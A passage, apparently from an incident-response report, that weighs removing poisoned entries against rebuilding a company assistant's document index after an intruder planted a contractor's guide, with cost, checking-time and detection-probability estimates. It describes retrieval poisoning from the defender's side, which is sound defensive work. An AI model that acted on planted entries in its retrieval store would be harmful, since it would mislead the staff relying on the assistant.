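| Checking time | About 2.5 hours | 42 hours | 833 hours |
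| Cost of new vectors | None | Under $1 | $2–16 |
| When it makes sense | The route is known and the records are intact | The problem is confined to one origin | An intruder could write to the database directly, or the records are missing |

The vector costs, based on the prices in Li and colleagues' estimate, are negligible. Almost all the expense of a rebuild is checking the documents. Rebuilding from the same folders without checking them would be fast and cheap, but it would bring back the contractor's guide. An unchecked rebuild would still be useful if somebody had altered only the vectors.

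Removal depends on finding every bad entry, which gets harder as the number of bad entries grows. If a tracing tool has an independent 3% chance of missing each one, it has about a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) of finding all of them when there are 40, compared with 86% when there are five. In practice, misses probably come in groups because copies resemble one another. Provenance records make up for much of this weakness, since a search by account or folder finds files regardless of wording.

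A rebuild is justified when the company can't tell how far the contamination spread. This would be true if an intruder held the ingestion software's credentials, could change the provenance records, or had access for longer than the logs go back. If a snapshot from before the contamination exists, restoring it may be quicker.

During a rebuild, the company can keep a small assistant running on the documents that finance and other owners have already verified, and add collections as people finish checking them. One person could check the 500 documents about payments, spending limits and safety in about a week, at five minutes each. The old index should stay offline as evidence, and nobody should copy entries from it to fill gaps in the new one.
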